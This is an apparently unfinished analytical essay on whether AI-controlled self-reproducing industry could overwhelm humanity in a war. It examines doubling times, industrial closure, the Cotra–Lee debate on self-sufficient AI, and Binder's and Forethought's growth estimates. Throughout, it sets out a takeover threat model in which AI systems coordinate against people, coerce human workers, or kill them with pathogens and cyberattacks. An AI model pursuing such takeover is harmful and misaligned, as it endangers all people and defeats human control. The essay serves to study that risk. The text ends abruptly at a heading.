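# Could self-reproducing machines dominate a planet once a war begins?

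## What is the argument, and what has to be true for it to work?

A self-reproducing machine population is a set of machines, factories, mines and power plants that together can make more of all their own parts. The world economy already reproduces itself, but billions of people do much of the work. One argument about the risks of artificial intelligence is based on an economy that could reproduce itself without human labor. According to this argument, if intelligent machines controlled such an economy and a war broke out between them and people, the machines could multiply fast enough to overwhelm humanity, even if they started with small numbers.

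The argument assumes that a war has begun and addresses only whether the machines would win it. The overall chance that machines come to dominate the planet through war is the chance of such a war multiplied by the chance that they would win it. Someone who thinks such a war is very unlikely can therefore still accept the whole argument.

The argument gets its force from a difference in how the two sides replace their losses. Comparing the roughly 18 years it takes to raise a human soldier with the minute or so between vehicles at a busy car plant overstates the machines' advantage. The 18 years matter little to a side that begins the war with billions of adults, and the minute leaves out the years it took to build the production line and the thousands of suppliers that feed it. The comparison should instead use the time a car industry would need to produce a second car industry.

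### Where the idea comes from

Writers have feared self-reproducing machines since at least the 1910s, according to the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* by the nanotechnology researchers Freitas and Merkle (2004). The military version of this fear comes mostly from K. Eric Drexler (1986). In *Engines of Creation*, he imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build other devices and copies of themselves, and warned that states could use them to build vast arsenals quickly. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, extended the worry to any arms production that advanced AI had fully automated.

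In both accounts, people command the machines and the war is between states. Later writers on AI risk treated the machines as a separate side in the conflict. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes in 2022 that AI systems no more capable than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman described takeovers in which people had already built the robot industry themselves, partly out of fear of rival states.

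Recent versions of the argument don't require molecular machinery, since robots, factories and enough machine intelligence to run both would suffice. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* reports that later analysis, some of it Drexler's own, found that microscopic replicating assemblers are far from the most efficient route to atomically precise manufacturing.

### The five premises

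Written out as a chain, the argument needs all of these:

1. Machines can do all the work of making machines.
2. Their doubling time is short compared with the length of the war.
3. Their production survives attack.
4. They fight as one side.
5. Numbers turn into control.

If the first premise fails, the machine side has to fight with what it holds on the first day and whatever it can trick or force people into supplying afterwards. The second premise can fail even if the first holds. A population that doubles every five years grows by only about a third in a two-year war, which is useful but hardly overwhelming. The third premise is about places as much as machines, because a smelter can't move away from a bomb as a robot can.

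The fourth premise, that the machines will coordinate, is easy to overlook because the phrase "the machines" implies it. Karnofsky stated it on Cold Takes in reply to the objection that many companies and governments would hold AI systems and so balance one another. He argued that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people, provided that the AIs are willing to coordinate. If they aren't, the total matters much less. In the interview with Patel, Shulman allowed that AI factions might instead coordinate badly and wreck one another.

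As for the fifth, an army can be large and still lack the reach, intelligence or staying power to govern anyone.

A chain of five premises is weaker than it feels. A reader who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole chain about 33 per cent. The estimates have to be conditional because the premises support one another. A machine population that doubles every few months can lose a great many factories and still grow, so confidence in the second premise should raise confidence in the third. Even if one of the premises were false, people could still be defeated in other ways. A machine side that already had enough weapons when the war began could win without building anything, and much of what Shulman described to Patel relies on cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, which depend far less on heavy industry.

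### Doubling time

The doubling time, written T, is the time a growing population takes to become twice as large. Call the number of machines under hostile control on the day fighting begins the starting stock, N0. If T stays constant, the number after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

A population of 1,000 machines that doubles every six months will double six times in three years, reaching 64,000. If it doubles every two years instead, it will reach only about 2,800 in that time. The exponent t/T is the number of doublings that fit into the war, which is why the second premise compares two durations. With a doubling time of one year, the population grows about 1,000-fold in a ten-year war but only 19 per cent in a three-month war.

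The doubling time, T, has to account for losses as well as construction. Suppose an industry can build 30 per cent of its own size each year while 10 per cent of it wears out. It grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in 3.8 years, compared with 2.6 years if nothing wore out. If an enemy destroys another 20 per cent each year, the industry stops growing and never doubles.

Drexler worked through the most famous example, which Freitas and Merkle reprint. He estimated that a molecular replicator would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. A device that places a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, the original working alone would have made 36 copies, but if every copy also built copies, there would be more than 68 billion. In less than a day, they would weigh a ton in total.

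A count of machines, such as the figure of 68 billion, means little until one knows how large they are and what they can do. If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, all those replicators together weigh little more than a milligram. Their total mass reaches a ton about eight hours later, after about 29 more doublings.

### Three ways for production to grow

Drexler's totals of 36 and 68 billion replicators both assume the same machine working at the same speed. The second total is larger only because the copies also make copies. The growth of ordinary factories likewise depends on how their output is used.

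A fixed factory adds machines at a steady rate, so the total grows linearly. If somebody also adds factories at a steady rate, output rises every year and the total grows roughly as the square of time. If the factories' own products build the new factories, the rate of building rises with the number of factories, and the total grows exponentially.

Suppose that one factory makes 1,000 machines a year and that new factories open at the start of each year. The totals produced are then:

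| Years | One factory throughout | One more factory each year | Factories double each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 55,000 | 1,023,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 210,000 | about 1.05 billion |

After three years the quadratic and exponential columns are nearly equal, and an intelligence agency counting finished machines could hardly tell which kind of growth it was seeing. After ten years they differ by a factor of almost nineteen. Exponential growth is decisive only if it continues long enough, and with a doubling time of one year, a short war would end too soon.

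There is a quick argument that humans would win a war against machines by default. People reproduce exponentially, because children grow up to have children. The output of the factories people build grows only linearly or quadratically, and exponential growth eventually overtakes both. The argument fails if AI automates production so completely that the machines reproduce themselves. Even then, the machines would need their own energy supply, because industry still runs largely on coal, oil and gas.

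The "unless" is valuable because it rightly focuses the dispute on the first premise. The claim about human growth is much weaker, because "eventually" could mean decades. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year needs about 70 years to double, and a child born on the first day of the war will not be ready to fight for about 18. In any shorter war, the human side's advantage comes almost entirely from its enormous starting population. War would also disrupt the birth rate, since people depend on farms and food distribution that an enemy could attack.

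### Closure, and what it is that reproduces

The factories in the second and third columns differ in who builds them. Engineers use the word "closure" for the degree to which a production system makes everything it needs to reproduce itself. A system with full closure needs nothing from outside.

In this sense, the whole industry reproduces, and no single machine in it has to be able to copy itself. A robot that assembles a second robot from a kit of parts has not reproduced, because it relies on mines, smelters, motor works and chip plants to produce the parts, and on power stations to run them all. Even Drexler's microscopic replicator was a small factory, with arms, chemical processors, a tape of instructions and a reader for the tape. He added that assemblers would not replicate by themselves, since they would need materials, energy and instructions. His imagined replicator floats in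 a bottle of chemicals that someone has already supplied.

T is therefore a property of the whole industry. If machines can build a robot in a week but need three years to build a power station, they will grow only as fast as they can build power stations once they have used up the spare electricity.

Even almost complete closure can fail to sustain exponential growth. Suppose an industry makes everything for its robots except one chip, which people supply at 10,000 a year. Once the stockpile is gone, the number of robots can rise by at most 10,000 a year, so growth is at best linear, however fast the rest of the industry could double. If people stop delivering the chip when the war begins, growth ends when the stockpile runs out. The machine side could then redesign its robots to work without the chip or seize a chip plant, but it would have to do either during the war.

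Shulman gave Patel a test for the minimum self-reproducing system, which he called a "seed". It must make more parts than it loses to decay, so that it can regrow an industrial base after a catastrophe. He thought a seed built with present technology would have to be very large, because of the supply chains behind things like semiconductor plants. A compact one would need much more flexible equipment, something like a distant descendant of the 3D printer. It could be less efficient than today's specialised factories as long as it made parts faster than they wore out.

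None of this limits AI software in the same way, because running another copy of a program takes only a spare computer. The hundreds of millions of AI workers in Karnofsky's estimate on Cold Takes are such copies, which could run on the hardware that trained the original. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* makes the same distinction. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, whereas even a perfected humanoid robot would take years to reach the millions. The title is the research group's term for the accelerating growth of physical production once automated factories build more and better automated factories. The premises about doubling time and closure concern this slower, physical growth. A vast population of AI programs could design factories and direct armies, but it would still have to wait for the factories to be built.

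### What counts as dominating

To "dominate" people can mean to outnumber, control or exterminate them, and each needs a different number of machines. Outnumbering people would take more than eight billion machines and wouldn't necessarily give them control, since chickens outnumber people by about three to one. Control could take far fewer machines if most people obey or some side with them. The number needed for extermination depends on the weapon. Spreading a pathogen takes few machines, but hunting down scattered survivors could take a great many. When Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that AI could "defeat" humanity, he meant that it could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so outnumbering people would not be enough.

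The aim also changes how much closure the machines need. If they control people, they can put them to work in the mines and chip plants that the machines cannot yet run alone. Killing everyone would remove that workforce at once, and the machines' industry would then have to run, repair and reproduce itself without human help.

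## Can machines make more machines without people?

No industry can yet make more machines without people. The most automated factories of 2026 still need people to repair machines and deal with surprises, and they buy parts from other factories that need people too. But nothing in logic or physics forbids a machine industry that makes everything it needs without human work. People disagree about how much human work is left and how hard the last of it will be to automate.

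### Von Neumann's machine

In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. People had argued that this was impossible because the machine would have to contain a complete description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on forever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which has an arm and a memory tape and moves about in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part and checks whether the tape calls for it. If so, it joins the part to the copy, and if not, it throws the part back. Once the copy's body is complete, the machine duplicates its tape onto a blank one inside the copy and switches the copy on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine duplicates it mark by mark without reading the marks as instructions.

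Von Neumann also worked out a rigorous version on an endless checkerboard. Every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbors. He proved that a pattern on this board could act as a general-purpose computer, build other patterns from instructions, and therefore build a copy of itself. The proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but the model leaves out physical problems such as smelting ore and replacing worn bearings.

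The imagined machine is also supplied with ready-made parts. If the parts are elaborate enough, reproduction becomes trivial. A robot could "reproduce" by pushing a fuse into a second robot that was otherwise complete. Some real demonstrations come close to this. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that in 2003 Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself from ready-made modules in 135 seconds. When Jones and colleagues wrote, nobody had built a machine that could copy itself unaided from raw materials.

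### NASA's lunar factory

NASA made the most detailed attempt to do without the free parts. According to Freitas and Merkle, the leaders of a 1980 summer study on space automation had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems. Robert Frosch, NASA's head, joined the discussions and insisted that the study cover them, and four participants broke away to design a factory for the Moon.

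The proposed lunar "seed" factory would weigh 100 tons. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs and dig up more soil for a chemical plant, which would separate out the useful elements. Other sections would cast and machine parts, then assemble them into new machines. A central computer would control the factory, which would sit under a roof of solar cells. Each year the seed would make another 100 tons of its own components.

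Freitas and Zachary (1981) chose both the 100-ton mass and the one-year replication time before doing the engineering. They explain that 100 tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, that it fell within the range of earlier estimates, and that Frosch had already used the figure in public. They picked the replication time on similar grounds and called their component figures "only crude estimates". The study is therefore poor evidence for any particular doubling time.

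A factory reaches closure when it can make all of its own parts. Every gap in its abilities calls for another machine, which may need parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose making each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds. If r is less than 1, a design with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 1,000/(1 − r) kinds, which is 2,000 when r is 0.5 and 10,000 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy makes all of its own parts, so some finite list exists, but the economy is a very large system to start from, and Freitas and Zachary conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient factory could be.

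The team did calculate closure for raw materials. It asked how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get all the chemical elements needed for one kilogram of its own machinery.

| Mix of elements in the machinery | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own simplified design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel resources, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
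| US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

For all three mixes, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would give more than 90 per cent closure. Almost all the digging would go towards the last few per cent, so Freitas and Gilbreath thought it might be cheaper to import 5 to 10 per cent of the factory's mass from Earth as "vitamins". This obstacle is smaller on Earth, where ores are far richer than lunar soil. But a factory with enough copper would still have a lot of work to do to turn it into a motor.

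The "vitamins", the parts the factory couldn't make for itself, would probably have been microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Their low weight would reduce launch costs, but a factory that ran out of bearings during a war would still stop. NASA declined to fund the project, so nobody found out how many vitamins the design would have needed.

### A printer that prints half of itself

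Adrian Bowyer invented RepRap, a desktop 3D printer designed to print its own parts. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) used one to print a set of parts, assembled them into a second machine and had that machine print one of its own parts. The first printer had made 48 per cent of the second's parts, excluding fasteners. Sells thought that a redesign could raise this to 67 per cent, and three new printing heads to 94 per cent. The rest would include motors, some of the electronics and the heating element. In these percentages, a motor and a plastic bracket each count as one part.

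RepRap's designers intended people to do the assembly. Jones and colleagues compared the printer to a flower and its owner to a bee, because the owner helps it reproduce and gets useful objects in return. About 4,500 RepRaps existed after two and a half years. But Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners print other printers, because factories make similar ones more cheaply. The same economics apply to the rest of industry. A firm that can buy a bearing has no reason to learn to make one, so ordinary commerce may automate much of production without bringing any one set of machines close to full closure.

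### What the most automated factories still use people for

Robots have been making robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where, Freitas and Zachary reported, 100 supervisors would oversee robots building other robots almost without human intervention. Today, at FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, 13 groups of robots and machine tools cut robot parts unattended for long hours, and if a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again. FANUC runs this kind of machining through nights and weekends without workers present. Workers still help assemble heavy units, alongside robots that can work safely near people.

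The Chinese company Xiaomi has a smartphone plant in Beijing that journalists call a "dark factory", meaning one that could run with the lights off. Xiaomi says the plant is 81 per cent automated. Schmidt reports in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* that a line there needs 220 employees to make 600 phones an hour, while a conventional line needed 450 to make 300, so each phone takes about a quarter as much labor. People clean the camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when an alarm sounds. According to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, robots also can't yet do supervision or maintenance.

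On 12 September 2026 the robot maker UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where humanoid robots help to build humanoid robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives its planned output as 10,000 a year. A line that produced a robot every ten minutes, day and night, would make more than 52,000 a year. At that rate, the planned output would take one eight-hour shift a day for about 208 days, which is closer to the schedule of an ordinary factory than to that of one that runs without people.

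Accounts differ on what the robots do there. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* describes them unloading, stacking and carrying components. Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* reports a stronger claim from company officials that robots with touch sensors pick up and install small components. Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that the factory still needs people and that UBTECH hasn't disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone, so the stronger claim is hard to assess. The plant also depends on a large network of suppliers. A UBTECH vice-president told reporters that Chinese robotics owes its position to the local firms that mass-produce gears, actuators and sensors.

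All these factories do best at repetitive work in a building designed for it. They are good evidence that machines can take over most of the labor in assembly, but much weaker evidence about the mines, power lines and chip plants that supply the assembly line.

### The Cotra–Lee debate

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. It means AI systems together with the factories, mines, power plants and robots that would let them maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every human died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The machines must be in place as well as capable. If people were still running the power stations when they died, AI that could have run them might not have time to build the necessary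 robots before the power failed. She expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, since companies will race to automate whatever they can.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee took the other side in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), published in the magazine *Asterisk*. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 per cent.

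They disagree partly about robot hands. Lee thinks today's robots can dance because dancing is a matter of physics, while picking something up without crushing it takes fine control of force and many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, and so lack the data to train a robot. But she added that self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by using radar and lasers, and that robot hands might do something similar. Cotra suspects that poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do.

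The best evidence for her view comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work if something intelligent guides them. But Binder acknowledges that people used remote manipulators only where nobody could be present, so it is less clear whether crude hands can work quickly and cheaply. Lee concedes some of this. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the equipment around them with bigger knobs.

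Lee worries more about reliability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate the trend if the output of good robots began to double every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but did not accept that breakdowns also fall predictably. Ten years ago, he said, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. Brooks similarly says of Waymo that getting a technology to work at scale is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

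A machine industry can run on unreliable robots as long as other robots can repair them quickly. Suppose a robot breaks after every seven days of work. If repairing it takes one day of another robot's labor, six-sevenths of all robot labor remains for other work. If the repair takes three and a half days, half remains, and if it takes seven, the robots do nothing but repair one another. It therefore matters a great deal that people still do the maintenance at Xiaomi.

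Some of the news from 2026 supports Cotra's view. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and Rzeczpospolita reports that UBTECH's humanoid sales rose by 268 per cent in the first half of the year. Mixnews reports, from results BMW released in June, that a humanoid made by Figure AI spent ten months of 2025 placing metal parts for welding at a plant that was building more than 30,000 cars. UBTECH says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, which removes one cause of stoppages. The robot still needs servicing, though, and the experts in Khaama Press say humanoids often struggle in unpredictable surroundings. Lee's other tests were cost and ease of repair, and rising sales don't show whether humanoids meet them.

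Lee argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge, because chips are very profitable and the plants can't keep up with demand. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

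The first reply seems stronger, but it depends on when the war begins. If AI systems have already worked beside the Taiwanese engineers for years, the machines lose little when the engineers disappear. If war comes sooner, the machines are in the situation Lee's thought experiment describes, and they make no new chips while they learn by trial and error.

Many of the remaining jobs are scattered. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. Few of them would justify the cost of a custom-built robot. He expects firms to buy cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and to hire a person for the rest. Cotra thinks nobody will have to automate these jobs one by one. She expects general-purpose robots to pick up physical jobs the way AI learned to write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions, at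 around the same time and from very broad training. She also thinks it possible to do without humanoid robots, with very capable AI directing laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule that out but thinks it could take decades.

### How few people would be enough?

Both of them expect a weaker milestone much sooner, in which AI would make all the decisions, robots would do most of the physical work, and people would do the rest. These people would wear head cameras and hear instructions through earpieces. They would need no special training, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

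Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people machines would need to make more machines. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She finds it plausible that millions of robots could one day bring the number down to thousands, as in nearly automated factories where somebody only picks things up and puts them down. Lee first answered that it would still take tens of millions, although he later said he didn't know the exact number. He argued that if a product needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

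Some of the gap between the estimates may come from measuring the amount of work in one and the number of people needed in the other. Suppose that 100,000 sites each need a person for 1 per cent of a working week. That is only 1,000 full-time jobs' worth of work, but it takes 100,000 people if somebody must be on hand at every site. Cotra's estimate of thousands would be realistic if the remaining tasks are concentrated in a few places or can wait for a traveling crew, while Lee's estimate of millions would be realistic if they are urgent and spread across the world.

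The number of human workers needed matters because a machine side that wanted to control people rather than exterminate them could keep using their labor. It could coerce or recruit a few thousand workers far more easily than tens of millions.

### If people must still do one task in 20

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and he thinks a few tasks that machines can't yet do would hardly slow it. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then, he expects, AI will probably have found a way to automate the remaining tasks.

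The arithmetic is right if "one task in 20" means a twentieth of the working hours. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year the shortage of workers would begin to slow growth after a little over four years. The argument also holds only if people are interchangeable. A former accountant can't adjust a chip-making machine unless an AI can talk her through it, and she can't do it from another continent. In peacetime, with good wages and several years to adapt, both problems look solvable.

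In a war, workers may refuse, flee or die. If only people can do a share s of the work, and a share a of the original workforce still works for the machines, the economy can produce at most a/s times its starting output. With s at 5 per cent and everyone at work, that gives Binder's factor of 20. With the same s, output can't rise above its starting level if only 5 per cent of the workforce stays. If 1 per cent stays, output falls to a fifth of that level, and if nobody stays, it falls to nothing once the machines have used up their stocks and the equipment has begun to fail. An economy that had already grown 20-fold would need all its workers, so losing half of them would halve its output.

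Relying on a small human workforce would help the machines if they could keep those workers obedient, but it would ruin them if they couldn't. People would also know which jobs were indispensable. A strike by the few technicians who can repair a chip plant would do damage far out of proportion to their number.

All this assumes that machines can't do the remaining tasks at all. Many of the jobs in Lee's forecast stay with people only because a person is cheaper, and in wartime machines could do them, though badly and at great expense. Suppose that robots supply 95 units of labor and people 5, and that the people leave. If robots need ten times as much labor as people for those tasks, the 5 units become 50, and matching the old output takes 145 units of robot labor. The robots have only 95, so output falls to about 66 per cent of its old level. If they need a hundred times as much, it falls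 to about 16 per cent. Carrying a box of parts across a factory floor would probably take robots relatively little extra labor, but keeping a chip plant running after its engineers have gone could take far more than a hundred times as much labor.

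## How fast could a self-reproducing industry grow?

If machines could already do every job, an industry with the right mix of factories could probably double in about a year using present technology. Today's economy has the wrong mix, so its first doubling would take about four or five years. Estimates of weeks or days depend on technology that nobody has built.

All these estimates assume full closure. If every task in an economy is essential, as in the model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, total production stays finite even when some tasks have infinite output.

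### Two quick estimates

One way to estimate a doubling time is to compare the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. A factory worth $1 billion that made $1 billion of new factory equipment each year would reproduce its own value in a year. If it made half as much, it would need two years.

Forethought applied this test to all US manufacturing. It reported that $5.4 billion of physical capital produced $2.6 billion of value added (the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it bought) in 2022. Both figures must be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added* (2025), which uses Bureau of Economic Analysis data, lists manufacturing's value added that year as $2,684.5 billion. The bureau's capital figures, in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, show that agriculture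 alone held $880 billion of fixed assets, so manufacturing can't have held only $5.4 billion.

Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. This assumes that the new factories stand idle until the old ones have finished duplicating themselves. If each new factory starts work at once, growth compounds and the formula becomes

T = 0.693 × capital ÷ yearly output

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. That gives 1.4 years, or 1.8 if a tenth of the capital wears out each year.

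Forethought starts from a doubling time of two years and makes different corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labor, which is roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought expects this to outweigh the missing labor costs. It also thinks excellent management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

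The management factor is the least reliable part, because it comes from the gap between average and top workers and firms today. The method also treats all manufacturing output as if it could be used to build factories. Nearly half of the value added in manufacturing in 2022 came from nondurable goods, which include food, paper and fuel. Some of these goods help to make machines, but others, such as breakfast cereal, do not.

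Forethought's other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and good direction might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot would earn back its cost in five months.

This estimate is too fast, because today's price covers only a small part of the factory's cost. Suppose firms normally spread that cost over ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, the price of each year's robots must cover a whole new set of factories, so the factory part of their cost rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises fivefold. In two years a robot would earn $480,000, which would almost cover a fivefold increase even if factory costs made up its entire price. Building factories in weeks instead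 of a year or two would also be expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then assumes that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, which AI could do almost for free, and this brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

The payback method is the weaker of the two, and Forethought gives it less weight. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces labor costing $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks. Both results value a robot's work at human wages, but that work is unlikely to stay that valuable once robots are plentiful. And however much a robot earns, the money can't buy another robot unless there are factories to build one.

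Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and its conclusions vary between about a year and "a few years". It compares this with the world's robots, whose number last took six years to double, and with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled about every two years. But a single product can grow quickly by taking a larger share of existing steel, power and labor, while an entire industry has to make more of them.

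### Following the inputs

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other, so it can show whether there would be enough steel and power to go round. Suppose an economy has 100 identical machines. Half of them work in steel mills, where each makes 10 tons of steel a year. The other half work in machine works, where each makes one new machine a year out of 10 tons of steel. The table for a year's production is:

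| Product | To the steel mills | To the machine works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0 | 500 tons | 500 tons |
| New machines | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The economy adds 50 machines to a stock of 100, so it grows by 50 per cent a year. If 10 machines wear out each year, it grows by 40 per cent. The new machines go equally to both industries, so the mills keep making exactly as much steel as the machine works need.

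Growth would be slower with a different mix. If 20 machines were in the mills and 80 in the machine works, the mills would make 200 tons of steel, enough for only 20 new machines. Three-quarters of the machine works would be idle.

John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine with the memory tape, also worked out how to find the fastest growth an economy can sustain. If the economy reinvests everything, its production has to satisfy

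x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in the example, and Dx is the equipment that replaces worn-out equipment. Bx is all the equipment the industries need, so gBx is the extra equipment they need to grow at rate g. For machines in the example, the equation is 50 = 0 + 10 + g × 100, so g is 0.4. With hundreds of industries, a computer solves for g and for the mix of industries that can grow that fast.

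Binder's estimate of a doubling roughly every year comes from doing this with the US government's 2017 tables, which track 402 industries, and with records of the equipment each industry holds. He replaced the workers with robots and computers, which the economy also has to produce. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives growth rates under various assumptions, which convert to these doubling times in years:

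| What the calculation includes | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers in place of workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and fuel, and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Also some consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the growth rate. In the fastest-growing economy, robot makers account for 1.4 per cent of output and data centers for 0.5 per cent. Construction accounts for about a fifth, and machinery for 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent today. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would double in about two years at today's working hours, before allowing for delays or consumption.

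Delays and consumption matter more. Binder assumes that equipment takes a month on average to become useful and that buildings take six months. His later article gives a doubling time of well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. The 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays, since it is twice a ten-month doubling time. With both delays and consumption included, the technical series gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, even when factories run day and night.

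In a war, much of the output that people now consume might go into weapons instead. That wouldn't speed up growth, because weapons don't build factories. If the machines put half their output into fighting, their growth would therefore be closer to the two-year estimate than the one-year estimate.

The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with coarser tables for 18 mostly rich countries. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data were unreliable, he got doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years. He found no reliable figures for China. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he said he would expect somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labor and less machinery.

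I find the input-output estimate more convincing than the payback method because it counts the mills and power stations as well as the robots.

But its tables are in dollars, and each line averages over many products, so it could miss one whose production is unusually hard to expand. A reader suggested that advanced chips might be such a product. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital, but acknowledged that the problem might be hidden within a broader category.

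### Starting from today's economy

The one-year figure applies to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. In the two-industry example, the economy with only 20 machines in its mills could correct the mix by sending every new machine to the mills. Ignoring wear, it would grow by 20 per cent in the first year, 33 per cent in the second and 50 per cent from then on. The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale, since it produces many consumer goods and services and relatively few machine tools.

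The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest route from today's mix of industries to the ideal one, without letting people's consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Utilities, chiefly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries, and Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size. If factories run day and night and new equipment starts work at once, utilities double in 2.4 years. If new equipment starts work after an average delay of half a year and half of output is reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

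Machines at war might expand their industry faster, because they wouldn't have to supply people. In the model, reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, which is limited by how fast the makers of machinery can expand. But the model never lets consumption fall below today's level. Machines that stopped supplying people could take over the electricity, trucks and workshops that now serve people, and so avoid some of the wait for new power stations.

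Starting small delays growth less than one might expect. Binder also considers investors who put part of national income into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent of national income each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. The difference is only about seven years because the industry itself doubles about once a year, and seven doublings roughly make up for a 130-fold smaller investment.

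The same arithmetic makes a head start valuable. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The same lead would mean twice the production if the doubling time were two years, and 16 times if it were six months. Early in the transition, the advantage would be less than fourfold, because energy output can't double in the first two years.

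### Why growth might speed up

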